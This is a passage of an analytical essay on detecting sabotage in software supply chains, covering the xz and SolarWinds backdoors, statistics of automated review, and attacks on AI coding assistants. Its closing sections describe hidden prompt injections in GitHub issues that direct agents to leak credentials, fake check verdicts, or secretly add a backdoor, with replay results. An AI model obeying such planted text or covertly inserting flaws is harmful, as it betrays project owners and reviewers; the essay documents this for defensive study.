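Many of the faulty commits were clumsy repairs of real bugs, so just deleting them would have brought the bugs back. Kroah-Hartman's patch series of 3 May removed seven commits outright and replaced another 31 with proper repairs. By 20 May, when he sent the work to Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, somebody had reversed one of the removals. In *Char/Misc driver fixes for 5.13-rc3*, Kroah-Hartman (2021) thanked more than 80 developers for helping with the cleanup.

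No published source gives the hours, so these estimates are rough. If re-reading each of the 435 commits took one hour, and writing and checking each of the 31 repairs took four, the job took 435 + 124 = 559 hours. If 80 developers each gave one eight-hour day, it took 640 hours. Both estimates come to about four months of full-time work for one person, though the true figure could easily be half or double that.

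Linux was well placed to do this because all the commits were in one project, with a public history and maintainers who knew the relevant code. A coding assistant's changes could be spread over thousands of projects, many of them private, and some with nobody left who understands them. At an hour per change, re-reading a million changes would take more than 500 working years, so investigators would need some way to decide which ones to read.

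### What language models add

A language model can read far more code than people have time for. This matters because checking a small patch can take as long as finding the bug, as a commenter called wtarreau argued under Edge's article. To confirm that a patch fixes a real problem, a reviewer has to repeat the contributor's analysis, and wtarreau thought Linux would have stalled decades ago if everyone in the chain had done that. Reviewers therefore rely on the contributor's reputation.

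AI coding assistants put more strain on this arrangement because they make patches easier to write without making them equally easy for a person to check. Pakki's tool was an early, small example. Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer at firms that adopted AI agents. Maintainers can respond by becoming more suspicious. After the Minnesota affair, the kernel developer Guenter Roeck said he was much less inclined to accept minor fixes from people he didn't know. Suspicion stops some bad code, and in 2026 a maintainer refused code from an AI agent, Claude Mythos 5. But suspicion also turns away honest newcomers.

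An AI reviewer can repeat the analysis for every patch, but how well depends heavily on what it can see. Qodo's *Already Fixed Too Late* (2026) looked for bugs that one pull request introduced and a later one fixed. Qodo's announcement of the study reports 1,258 of them. In some of the projects, bugs had got past AI reviewers as well as human ones. Qodo blames the habit of reviewing a change without the rest of the codebase. Wu and Lu's patches exploited the same habit, since the danger lay outside the lines they changed.

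Qodo sells review software and used its own product to find the bugs, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation. The method also leaves out any bug that nobody has fixed, which would include a successful backdoor. Because the study measured only bugs that review missed, it gives neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate.

Tests with planted attacks do give detection rates, such as the 50–60% in PRWeaver. That is poor for a last line of defence, but may still improve on what projects have now. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) write in *Not In My Git Yard* that only luck and manual review stopped the known attempts to plant backdoors in widely used open-source projects. An AI reviewer that catches half of the attacks that people miss would be well worth having, as long as it doesn't raise more false alarms than people can handle.

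### Ten malicious changes in a million

Suppose 10 changes in 1,000,000 are malicious, a tenth as many as in the earlier example. Investigators use the same check, which catches 90% of malicious changes and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Those rates would be very good by the standards of current tests.

The check finds 9 of the 10 but also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. At an hour per flag, reading them all would take more than five working years. That is a hundredth of the work of reading everything, so the check is useful, but a reviewer who finds only false alarms for months may stop paying attention before reaching the first correct flag.

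Catching more of the harmful changes would barely help, because a check that caught all 10 would still produce 10,000 false alarms. For half of its flags to be right, the check could flag only about 9 harmless changes in the million, a false alarm rate of 0.0009%.

Current tests are much too small to show whether any reviewer achieves that. The pull-request test by Chen, Wang and colleagues included 50 harmless changes. A reviewer that flagged none of them could still have a false alarm rate of almost 6%, since a reviewer with that rate would flag none of 50 harmless changes about one time in 20. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below 9 in a million, a reviewer would have to check about 330,000 harmless changes without a false alarm.

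Counting flags by contributor can help. A contributor with 435 harmless changes would get about four false alarms on average. If that contributor also submitted all 10 malicious changes, the expected number of flags would rise to about 13, which would stand out. But a careless contributor would stand out too, as Pakki did, and the method fails if the saboteur uses several accounts.

### Why a second check may add little

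Suppose investigators run a second check with the same error rates and read only the changes that both checks flag. If the checks are independent, the second wrongly flags 1% of the 10,000 harmless changes that the first flagged, or about 100. It also flags 90% of the 9 malicious ones, or about 8. Roughly one in 13 of the remaining changes is malicious, and a small team could read all 108 in a few weeks. But the investigators miss an average of about two malicious changes instead of one.

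Independence means that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Among harmless changes, a flag from the first check must not make a flag from the second any more likely, and the same must hold among malicious changes. If each check flags a share p of the harmless changes, and r is the correlation between their flags (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), then the share that both flag is

p² + r × p × (1 − p).

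When p is 1%, the first term is tiny, so even a small correlation matters a lot. The table applies the same correlation to the malicious changes.

| Correlation | Malicious changes flagged by both | Harmless changes flagged by both | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 100 | 1 in 13 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 1,090 | 1 in 134 |
| 0.5 | 8.6 | 5,050 | 1 in 592 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,112 |

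A correlation of 0.1 between the checks produces almost eleven times as many false alarms as independent checks would. At 0.5, the second check removes only about half of the false alarms.

Two checks built on the same model could well be highly correlated. If a model flags a harmless change because it uses an unusual library, a second copy with different instructions will probably flag it for the same reason. Using another company's model may help less than hoped, because different models often invent the same non-existent package names. Neither that finding nor the repeated passwords shows how often AI reviewers make the same mistakes, but investigators could measure this by running both checks on a large set of harmless changes and counting how many both flag.

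Shared blind spots matter just as much when investigators try to miss fewer attacks by acting on a flag from either check. Two independent reviewers that each catch 55% of attacks would together catch about 80%, because both would miss only 0.45 × 0.45, or 20%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second reviewer adds nothing. A model that reviews code written by another copy of itself may add nothing for the same reason.

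A second check is more likely to be independent if it uses different evidence. The compiler warnings and memory tools in Wheeler's study make many mistakes, but they are unlikely to make the same ones as a language model. A human reviewer brings other knowledge, but less of it if they have already seen the model's verdict. Checking the contributor's identity doesn't involve reading the code. Kroah-Hartman had no bug to object to in the one patch from Wu and Lu's experiment that got into the kernel, but he removed it because it came from someone using a false name.

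## xz Utils and SolarWinds, where the shipped program differed from the reviewed source

The Minnesota researchers sent their flawed patches to a public mailing list, where a careful enough reviewer could have caught them. Reviewers had less of a chance with the SolarWinds and xz Utils attacks, because the program people installed didn't match the source developers could read. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, intruders altered the company's code during the build. In 2024, a trusted maintainer of xz Utils published a release containing a crucial piece of the attack that wasn't in the project's repository.

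### An obliging newcomer

xz Utils is a free set of tools for compressing files. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages use it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), yet for most of its history it depended on one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin.

In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the xz project a small, harmless patch. Jia Tan kept sending patches, and Russ Cox, who documents the attack in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), sees nothing wrong with the early ones even in hindsight. One of them fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds, a safeguard against tampered software.

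In April 2022 unfamiliar accounts began to complain that Collin was too slow. "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer," wrote one called Jigar Kumar. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby, but said Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Many of the complainers' email addresses had never appeared elsewhere online, even in leaked data, and Cox thinks the accounts were probably fake. Keeping up several false identities for months took patience in 2022, but an AI agent can now run fake accounts itself.

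The pressure worked, and by the end of 2022 Jia Tan could add code to the repository directly. In March 2023 they published their first release as a maintainer. Wu and Lu, by contrast, had tried to get flawed patches past a maintainer.

### Preparing the ground

In June 2023 an account called Hans Jansen submitted a change to make xz faster. The change used a feature that lets a program choose between versions of a function as it starts up, and the backdoor later used the same feature to take control. On its own, the change could have been an innocent optimisation, and Collin accepted it.

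The next month Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs with huge numbers of generated inputs, to switch the feature off when testing xz. The feature did cause trouble for the tests, so the request looked reasonable. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) explains that an automatic check labelled the request ready to merge because Jia Tan was a registered contact for xz. In effect, OSS-Fuzz relied on Collin's trust in Jia Tan.

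In November 2021, Jia Tan also sent a patch to libarchive, a library for reading and writing archive files, that replaced one function with a less safe version. The maintainers approved it without noticing anything odd. Lins and colleagues knew who had written the patch but still couldn't tell whether it was related to the xz attack. A coordinated campaign would leave small, plausible weaknesses like this in other projects, but a careless contributor could too.

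### What the release archive added

On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added test files with the backdoor's code hidden inside them. A compression project needs damaged and unusual files to test its software, and long before Jia Tan arrived, the xz documentation had explained that many of these files were handmade and had no source code. A reviewer could see the files but couldn't usefully read them.

Version 5.6.0 came out the next day. Like many older projects, xz published its source code as two archives. GitHub automatically made one from the repository. The maintainer made the other on their own computer, adding generated files so that users would need fewer tools to build the program. Linux distributions, which assemble thousands of packages into an operating system, often build from the maintainer's archive. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular internet servers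 depend on, and only 10 clearly used the automatic archive.

Jia Tan had altered one of the extra files in the archive so that, during the build, it took the hidden code out of the test files and put it into the finished library. Someone who read only the repository would have missed this file, and its presence in the archive wasn't suspicious because several similar files normally appear only there. Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, Collin's page about the incident, confirms that the trigger was never in the repository and that the test files are harmless without it.

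The real target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't normally use xz, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified it in a way that also loaded the xz library. Whoever held the attacker's private key could then run commands on an affected server without logging in.

### Slow logins

The backdoor was well hidden but had bugs. In early March, Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, began reporting errors in the xz library on Red Hat's distributions. Jia Tan published a supposed fix, which Cox calls a misdirection, and then replaced the test files to remove the real cause. Version 5.6.1 followed on 9 March. Hans Jansen reappeared to ask Debian to adopt it, and other unknown accounts supported his request.

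Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on his Debian machines were using a lot of processor time, and he had also seen Valgrind errors. Freund (2024), *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the new library and 0.3 seconds without it. At first he thought somebody had tampered with Debian's package, but he traced the problem to the xz project itself and published his findings on 29 March.

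CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz* reports that the backdoored versions had by then reached Fedora, Debian, Kali Linux, openSUSE and Arch Linux, though mostly in pre-release editions. Freund, who wrote that he was not a security researcher, found the backdoor because it made a program slower. A better-tested version might have given him no reason to investigate.

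Collin then reviewed Jia Tan's work for Tukaani commit by commit and marked most of it as fine, often with just "OK". Jia Tan had about 450 commits in the repository, and Collin could have removed all the malicious files by dropping eight of them. A reviewer who sampled 20 of the 450 at random would have had about a 70% chance of missing all eight.

One other change is closer to the deniable flaws in Craver's contest. In late February Jia Tan added a stray full stop to a build file. It broke a check for a sandbox, which limits the damage a compromised program can do, so the build left the sandbox out. Collin calls this sabotage, and given everything else Jia Tan did, he is very probably right. But his review also lists ordinary typos and small bugs by the same person. If the backdoor had never been discovered, a developer who found the full stop would most likely have deleted it without investigating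 further.

### A file swapped during the build

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. According to Krebs on Security (2021), the company sent customers an update in October 2019 that contained test code planted by intruders. By February 2020 the intruders were adding a real backdoor. MITRE ATT&CK's *SUNSPOT* (2021) attributes the tool they used to APT29, a group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence.

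CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes how the tool ran on a build server and waited for an Orion build to start. It then replaced one source file with an altered copy and restored the original when the build finished. A developer who opened the file before or after the build would have seen normal code. The intruders also took care to avoid build errors, which would have prompted developers to investigate.

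Source review could not have found this, because the altered code never entered the project's history. The company might have noticed the code's effects on customers. SC Media reports that SolarWinds later identified two customer support inquiries that seemed related to the attack, and acknowledged that they may have been missed chances to detect it.

A statistical audit that compared customers' copies to find code aimed at certain customers wouldn't have helped either. The intruders gave everyone who installed the update the same backdoor and chose their victims afterwards. Only a few hundred customers received further malicious tools, according to SecurityWeek.

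### Signatures

To create a digital signature for a file, the signer's computer calculates a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file is unchanged and that the holder of the secret key signed it. Developers can sign individual commits as well as releases.

Signing is a good defence against impostors, but the xz attacker, Jia Tan, was a real maintainer who created both of the bad archives and signed them with valid signatures. Signed commits would have changed little, since Jia Tan was entitled to make them. At SolarWinds the intruders bypassed commits, and the company signed the altered program itself. The Miasma attackers' poisoned packages had valid signatures for much the same reason.

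Signatures did help with the cleanup. Collin could tell users that he had made every archive carrying his own signature, so they knew which releases to distrust. When a coding assistant writes the code, though, the signature usually identifies only the developer whose key the tool is using. Labels on AI-written commits are meant to show that an assistant was involved.

*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* also proposes a public log of every signature. Lins and colleagues explain that if a thief uses a developer's key, such a log lets the developer spot a release they never made. I see less benefit in the xz case, where the log would have shown a maintainer signing a release, as expected. The proposal's requirement that several people review each change is more relevant, because Jia Tan could publish without anyone else's approval.

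### Build records and SLSA

A build record describes how a program was made. The best-known standard is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which defines levels of assurance for builds. Google introduced it in 2021, and the Open Source Security Foundation now maintains it.

At level 1, a project publishes a record of the finished file's hash and how the project built it, normally including the source version. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the record, so a developer can't simply write a false one. Level 3 requires the service to isolate each build from other builds and to keep the signing key away from the steps the developer controls.

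To check a record, a user verifies its signature, compares the hash in the record with the downloaded file's hash, and confirms that the source and build service are the expected ones. The last step is easy to neglect, but without it a valid record for the wrong source will pass.

Jia Tan packed both malicious archives by hand, so no hosted service could have truthfully recorded building them. A distribution that required level 2 records for source archives would have rejected them. Jia Tan could still have put the altered file in the repository, but then Collin and anyone else could have read it. Build records are mainly useful against a malicious maintainer because they push the attack into the repository, where reviewers might catch it.

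These records would have helped less with SolarWinds. They would have named the right source and server, even though the server had compiled different code. The isolation at level 3 is meant to make this sort of interference harder, but if intruders control the build service itself, its records are no more reliable than the programs it builds.

### Reproducible builds

Reproducible builds remove the need to trust a single build machine. The developers first remove everything that makes builds differ, such as the current time or the order in which files are listed. They then publish the source and describe the build environment, including exact tool versions. Somebody else repeats the build on a separate machine and compares the results. If even one bit differs, either the build isn't fully reproducible or somebody has tampered with it.

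Rebuilding Orion from the stored source, on a machine the SolarWinds intruders hadn't reached, would have produced a program without the backdoor. Comparing it with the shipped program would have revealed the mismatch at once. Customers couldn't have done this because Orion's source was private, so SolarWinds or an auditor would have had to run the second build.

Open-source distributions are now close to making reproducibility the norm. In *bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) announced in May that Debian had begun to keep new packages out of "testing", the edition that becomes its next stable release, if it can't reproduce them. The rule also applies to packages that used to be reproducible but no longer are, though maintainers can ask for exceptions. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported that over 98% of packages, or 23,728, had been reproduced.

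Debian's new rule would probably not have stopped the xz backdoor. Lins and colleagues point out that reproducing a build doesn't help if it starts from a compromised archive. Debian built xz from Jia Tan's archive, so a second machine given the same archive would have produced the same backdoor, and the package would have passed.

### Building from two starting points

*How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) proposes a better version of the test: building xz once from the maintainer's archive and once from GitHub's automatic copy of the repository. The archives can differ for good reasons, such as when a maintainer adds ready-made manual pages. But if the extra files don't affect the program, the two builds should still be identical.

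Malka is a developer of NixOS, a Linux distribution that had also shipped the bad version. When he ran his test on NixOS, the two libraries matched because the backdoor was designed for other distributions and had not activated. He then changed a setting to switch the backdoor on and repeated the test. This time, the library from Jia Tan's archive was 48 kilobytes larger than the other.

The title of Malka's article is therefore a slight overstatement, as he admits in a footnote. The test as he first ran it on NixOS would have missed the xz backdoor. On Debian or Fedora, where the backdoor was active, I think the test would have exposed it on the first day if somebody had been running the test and had taken a mismatch seriously.

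False alarms would depend on how consistently a package builds to the same binary. Malka checked the core packages in 17 versions of NixOS from 2017 to 2023 and found that xz was reproducible in all of them. In 12 versions, one or two other packages were not reproducible. These were usually the same ones, so a distribution could exclude them from the check.

Comparing two builds can't reveal a backdoor that the compiler adds to both. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) describes efforts to reduce this risk by building the compiler from as few precompiled programs as possible. Neither the xz attack nor the SolarWinds attack needed a compromised compiler.

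Some developers want to restrict the build instead. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes letting each phase of a build open only the files it should need. Compiling a library shouldn't involve test files, so the code hidden in xz's test files would have stayed there. The rule would have allowed the malicious SolarWinds file, because that file replaced an ordinary source file.

| Method | Would it have exposed xz? | Would it have exposed SolarWinds? |
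|---|---|---|
| Signed commits and releases | No | No |
| Build record from a hosted service | Yes, if distributions had required one for the archive | Probably not, with intruders on the build server |
| Repeating the official build elsewhere | No | Yes, on a clean machine |
| Building from the repository and comparing | Yes, where the backdoor was active | Yes, on a clean machine |
| Keeping test files out of compilation | Yes | No |

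All these methods check whether a program matches its source. If a coding assistant puts a flaw into the source itself and a maintainer accepts it, every signature, record and rebuild will still be correct.

### Comparing a release with the one before

Another approach is to look for what a new version does that the old one didn't. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) compared compiled copies of the xz library from before and after the attack. GPT-5 summarised the differences and correctly classified them as malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini classified them as harmless when using its own summaries, but got the right answer when given GPT-5's. The method is promising because it needs no source code and could in principle work on a program like Orion. However, GPT-5's training data probably included accounts of the xz backdoor, which had been widely known for over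 a year.

Lily, a tool by Kokkonis and colleagues, runs the program instead of reading it. It feeds generated inputs to the new version and records the kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm if an input triggers a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and absent when the old version gets the same input. In one test case, a file-transfer server opened a connection for an attacker when given a particular username, but not when given ordinary ones.

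In ten-minute runs, Lily detected 90% of backdoors in single commits and 83% in full releases. It wrongly flagged harmless commits in 0.2% of runs and harmless releases in 4.3%. The alarms were quick to check. For example, one project's releases differed by about two million lines on average, and Lily's report pointed to 11 of them.

These numbers are much better than those in the earlier example. With 10 backdoors in a million commits, Lily would find 9 and raise about 2,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 220 would be a real backdoor, compared with one in 1,100. But the test used only 13 backdoors, ten of them created for research, and xz was not among them. Lily also looks for backdoors that do something unusual when triggered. A missing check on whether a user may open a file is a different kind of flaw, and the program may behave normally while it gives an unauthorized user access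 to the file.

### Time zones and a false trail

After the discovery, people searched the xz repository for clues to Jia Tan's identity. Every commit carries a date and time zone taken from the settings of the computer that made it. Most of Jia Tan's commits showed the time zone of China and Singapore, but a few showed those of eastern Europe and the Middle East.

Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, counted 676 commits in the first group and 14 in the second. He suspected that the second group marked visits to an intelligence agency, and he named a country. He also suggested that investigators check flight records.

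Routine patch editing could also explain the odd commits, which all carried Finnish winter or summer time. Collin lives in Finland, and a maintainer who edits a contributor's patch can leave the contributor's name on it while the date comes from the maintainer's computer. Nossum (2024), replying in the same discussion, called these "normal boring maintainer edits". Two days after his first message, Colomar found that some of the most recent odd dates came from Jia Tan reprocessing Collin's commits, and he withdrew that part of the argument as a red herring. A moderator at Openwall (2024), which hosts the mailing list, had already warned that anyone can fake a time zone.

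Defected is a tool that applies this theory by looking for suspicious time-zone changes in a project's history. Defected's *The XZ Utils backdoor* reports that the tool examined 2,676 commits and flagged three people.

| Person flagged | Commits | Time-zone changes |
|---|---|---|
| Lasse Collin | 2,102 | 36 |
| Jia Tan | 449 | 14 |
| Jonathan Nieder | 9 | 4 |

Defected treats Collin and Nieder as false alarms. Its threshold is only two changes, and Finland changes its clocks twice a year. The repository goes back to 2007, so daylight saving alone could account for more than 30 of Collin's 36 changes.

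The tool's closer analysis found two apparent journeys from eastern Europe to Asia that Jia Tan couldn't have made, one in little more than an hour in June 2023 and the other in under three hours in February 2024. The February journey appeared because Collin had made small edits to two of Jia Tan's commits and, by agreement, saved them under Jia Tan's name, as his review explains. The June commit also shows Finnish time, so it may well have a similar explanation.

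Defected therefore identified the right person for at least one wrong reason. It also found a suspicious change in Collin's history, but its guide gives that change little weight because Collin created xz. This is sensible, but by early 2024 Jia Tan was also an established maintainer and could have been given the same benefit of the doubt.

### Working hours

Working hours are harder to fake than a time zone, as Bachmeyer (2024) argued in the same mailing-list discussion. Ignoring the stated time zones, he found that about 85% of Jia Tan's commits were made between 12:00 and 17:00 UTC. Excluding the rush of 2024, the share was 91%.

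In the time zone Jia Tan claimed, those hours run from 8 p.m. to 1 a.m. Bachmeyer thought this looked more like a team keeping office hours somewhere else. It also fits someone with a day job who writes free software in the evening, which is common in open source. Bachmeyer called the timing a weak indicator and expected false positives, but thought it would be more useful combined with other signs, such as outside pressure to accept a contributor.

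### How fast somebody gains trust

Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, searched the histories of xz and 19 similar projects for people who had gained influence unusually quickly. The first search was for fairly new contributors who had merged their own pull requests without review. Out of 1,996 people who had opened pull requests, it returned Jia Tan and three others. The second search, for people who had written a large share of a project's commits in a short part of its history, also returned Jia Tan and three others.

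Nealon investigated everyone else and found nothing wrong. One person appeared in both lists because they had just taken over as their project's main maintainer, which requires even an honest successor to do many of the things Jia Tan did. They had met the previous maintainer in person before taking over.

Four names are few enough to check by hand, which makes this more practical than the time-zone analysis. However, Nealon wrote the searches after reading about Jia Tan and adjusted them on data that included the xz attack, so finding Jia Tan again is a weak test. The searches also raised three false alarms among about 2,000 people. At that rate of 0.15%, around 1,500 innocent people would come under suspicion on a platform with a million contributors.

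Kokkonis and colleagues report that an older machine-learning model, which looks for unusual contributor behaviour, caught 15 of 19 attacks (79%) with an average false-positive rate of 10.75%. That many false alarms would overwhelm a large project. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) found that Jia Tan made larger changes to each file than Collin did, and that Jia Tan's influence on the repository peaked around the time of the attack. But *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) concludes that such patterns are still hard to tell apart from those of an enthusiastic honest contributor.

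*S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) reports a similar view among security professionals at an industry meeting, who thought that the intent behind a commit could be inferred only from its outcome. A project can still use a contributor's history to decide where to look first, especially if it has only a few contributors to check.

A coding assistant leaves less of this kind of evidence. When it works under a developer's identity, the time zone, working hours and years of earned trust belong to the developer. Investigators would have to group the commits by tool or model before they could look for anything unusual.

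## Attacks that reached many projects at once, 2025–2026

The xz and SolarWinds attackers each tampered with one program and relied on its users to spread it. Other attackers have put malicious code directly into hundreds of projects, or targeted the coding assistants that developers use on everything they write. An attack on this scale leaves evidence in many places, and if the pieces have something in common, investigators who find one can use it to find the rest.

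### GlassWorm

In March 2026 the security company Aikido found malicious code in at least 151 GitHub repositories and blamed an attacker known as GlassWorm. *Glassworm Is Back* (Makari, 2026) dates the break-ins to 3–9 March. Aikido had first seen the technique a year earlier, in JavaScript packages.

The GlassWorm attacker wrote the harmful code in Unicode characters that are invisible in nearly every editor and review page. Trojan Source also used invisible characters, but to rearrange visible code. A reviewer of GlassWorm's code sees what looks like an empty piece of text next to a decoder, a few lines of visible code that turn the hidden characters back into a program and run it. In earlier GlassWorm attacks, that program downloaded a second one that could steal passwords and access tokens.

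A reviewer who understood the decoder would have been suspicious, because legitimate software has no reason to run an empty piece of text. But the commits also contained harmless edits, such as documentation changes, new version numbers and small bug fixes, all in the project's style.

Makari got the figure of 151 by searching GitHub for the decoder, and considers it an undercount because many affected repositories had already disappeared. OpenSourceMalware's *GlassWorm Invades GitHub, NPM, VS Code, and Python* puts the total at more than 430 GitHub projects. Security companies had published three separate reports on 13 and 14 March about malicious packages, repositories, editor extensions and Python code, and OpenSourceMalware concluded that all three described one campaign.

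### Did a language model write the harmless edits?

Tom's Hardware's *Invisible malicious code attacks 151 GitHub repos and VS Code* said the attackers appeared to be using language models to write convincing cover commits. Makari's own report is less definite and gives two possible explanations for edits that suited each project so well. The attackers may have used AI, or they may have adapted earlier commits and force-pushed them, overwriting part of a repository's recorded history. In the second case, the harmless edits would match the project's style because the project's own developers had written them.

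Makari's main argument for some kind of automation is that writing more than 151 tailored edits by hand "simply isn't feasible", which seems too strong. If each edit took ten minutes, 151 would take about 25 hours, which a few people could manage in the seven days of the attack. AI would certainly have made the job easier, but the number of edits doesn't show that the attackers used it.

Investigators could test the other explanation, that the attackers reused existing edits, by comparing each harmless edit with a copy of the project downloaded before the attack. If the edit isn't in that copy, either a model or a patient person could have written it. Makari's report doesn't include this comparison, so the role of AI in GlassWorm remains unproven.

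Under either explanation, reviewers can't treat a familiar style as a sign of honesty. But the GlassWorm campaign wasn't deniable, because nobody could pass off a hidden program and its decoder as a mistake.

### A tampered copy of Claude Code

GlassWorm had to get into each repository separately. An attacker who tampers with a coding assistant can reach every project its users open.

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI and runs a marketplace for extensions. On 29 October 2026, the marketplace served tampered copies of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cursor's *Security notice* says the copies were available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time and affected at most 5,000 users.

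The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It sent the attacker details about the computer and its user, and added the attacker's key to those accepted for remote login. It then tried to turn on remote login and keep a connection open to the attacker's server.

The last part mostly failed. Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, explains that on a Mac the code checked whether remote login was off, but usually lacked permission to find out. It took the resulting error to mean that remote login was already on, so it never tried to turn it on. Cursor also says this step would have failed except in highly unusual circumstances. However, Hall notes that the backdoor could still have worked on a Mac whose owner already used remote login.

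None of these accounts describes the extension changing anyone's code, but it could have, because an extension runs with its user's permissions and can reach their source files. If each of the 5,000 users worked on three separate projects, the attacker could have reached 15,000 codebases through one tampered extension.

Hall works for Phorion, a security company that reported detecting the backdoor. OpenSourceMalware also disclosed it, according to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026). Phorion sells software that monitors what programs do on Macs, which is well suited to catching this attack because a code editor rarely needs to change the list of remote-login keys. It is less clear what first led to the backdoor's discovery. Cursor says it removed the extension as soon as it detected the problem, but doesn't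 credit a discoverer.

### Where the tampering happened

Cursor reported in *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, that the attacker used a stolen credential to put the tampered copies of the official extension straight into the marketplace's cache, a store of files kept ready for download. Anthropic hadn't published them, and Open VSX, the public registry that supplies the marketplace, never contained the malware. Early reports, including Hall's, had said that someone had compromised the official extension, which could have suggested a break-in at Anthropic.

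A routine comparison of the cached files with the originals in Open VSX should therefore have exposed the swap. It would have worked like the two-build test for xz, but without building anything.

The attacker got into Cursor through Fireworks, which trained and ran AI models for Cursor. Fireworks exposed an access key, which the attacker used to copy recordings of coding-agent sessions. A few recordings contained login credentials, which the attacker used to reach other systems. Investigators will want companies to keep such recordings, but the companies will need to remove credentials first.

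The first notice named only version 2.1.313 of the extension. The next day's update, which also appears in Cursor's Japanese edition, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, added version 2.1.312. An administrator who had searched company computers only for 2.1.313 could have wrongly concluded that they were safe.

### Plugin4Shell

Six weeks before the Cursor incident, the security company AIR described a flaw that let someone swap a coding assistant's plugins. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported the flaw in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

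Plugin marketplaces approve a specific version of a plugin and record its commit identifier, a string calculated from the contents. The assistants never checked the code they received against that identifier, so whoever controlled the plugin's repository could make a request for the approved version return different code, without the user having to click anything.

Gemini CLI differed in the details but also lacked the final check. Four competing companies had made the same mistake, much as the contestants in Craver's competition had come up with the same trick.

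The repair is a short check in which the assistant compares the code it has received with the approved identifier and stops if they don't match. Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their assistants by 21 September. Microsoft had not yet fixed Copilot, and Google didn't plan to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter that it says were unaffected, so it has an interest in making the flaw sound serious. But the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI support its central finding.

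Plugin4Shell would also have misled anyone investigating an attack. According to Constantin, an affected assistant reported a clean installation of the approved version even when it had installed something else. Installation logs from a thousand companies would all have shown the approved version's identifier, so investigators would have had to examine the installed files to find the malicious plugin.

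### Hidden text on GitHub

An attacker may be able to misdirect an assistant through the text it reads, without tampering with the assistant itself. Many projects now use AI agents to sort issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account can file. The agents usually receive an issue's raw text, which can include comments that GitHub doesn't display, so an agent can read text that a maintainer looking at the same issue doesn't see.

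Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026. They found 2,281 with hidden text addressed to AI agents, across 435 repositories, and grouped them into four categories by use.

| Use | Findings | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent claims a task so that other agents leave it alone |
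| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | A team asks its AI reviewer to comment in Japanese |
| Restricting or identifying agents | 345 | 15% | A project tells agents not to fill in a section meant for people |
| Attacking somebody else's agent | 43 | 2% | An outsider tells an agent to reveal its login credentials |

The 43 attacks amount to about one in every 3.3 million items. This is a minimum, since Nakibly and Babo didn't count visible instructions or text in code, commit messages and agents' instruction files. They also found four attacks in READMEs, the introductory pages of repositories.

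The attacks were rare but often carefully targeted. More than half addressed a particular agent the project ran, and nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only by reading the project's setup. Nineteen tried to steal secrets. Another eight tried to make an agent give a false verdict, such as reporting that an issue had already passed a check.

One attack especially resembles the sabotage a coding assistant could commit. The owner of a small chat program had an agent write new features that users requested. One request contained hidden instructions to give the requester a million points whenever anyone used the new command, and to keep this secret during review. If the agent had complied, it would have added a backdoor to the owner's program, even though nobody had tampered with the model or the tool.

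### Would the attacks have worked?

Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, giving each model imitation tools so that it couldn't do harm. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast OpenAI model, fully or partly carried out eight of the attacks, and the other four models carried out none. When the researchers removed the hidden comments, Luna no longer carried out any.

Each model faced each attack only once, so a score of zero does not show that a model would always resist. A model that obeyed 5% of such attacks would still have about a one-in-nine chance of obeying none of the 43. Luna's result may also matter more than the number suggests, because projects tend to choose small, cheap models for agents that read every new issue.

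When Nakibly and Babo checked on 10 November, long after the attacks were posted, 34 of the 43 were still intact, and only one of the targeted projects had removed an attack. Maintainers had closed some of the issues, but closing an issue doesn't delete its text. The remaining text is a risk to agents that may read it later, but it is useful to investigators.

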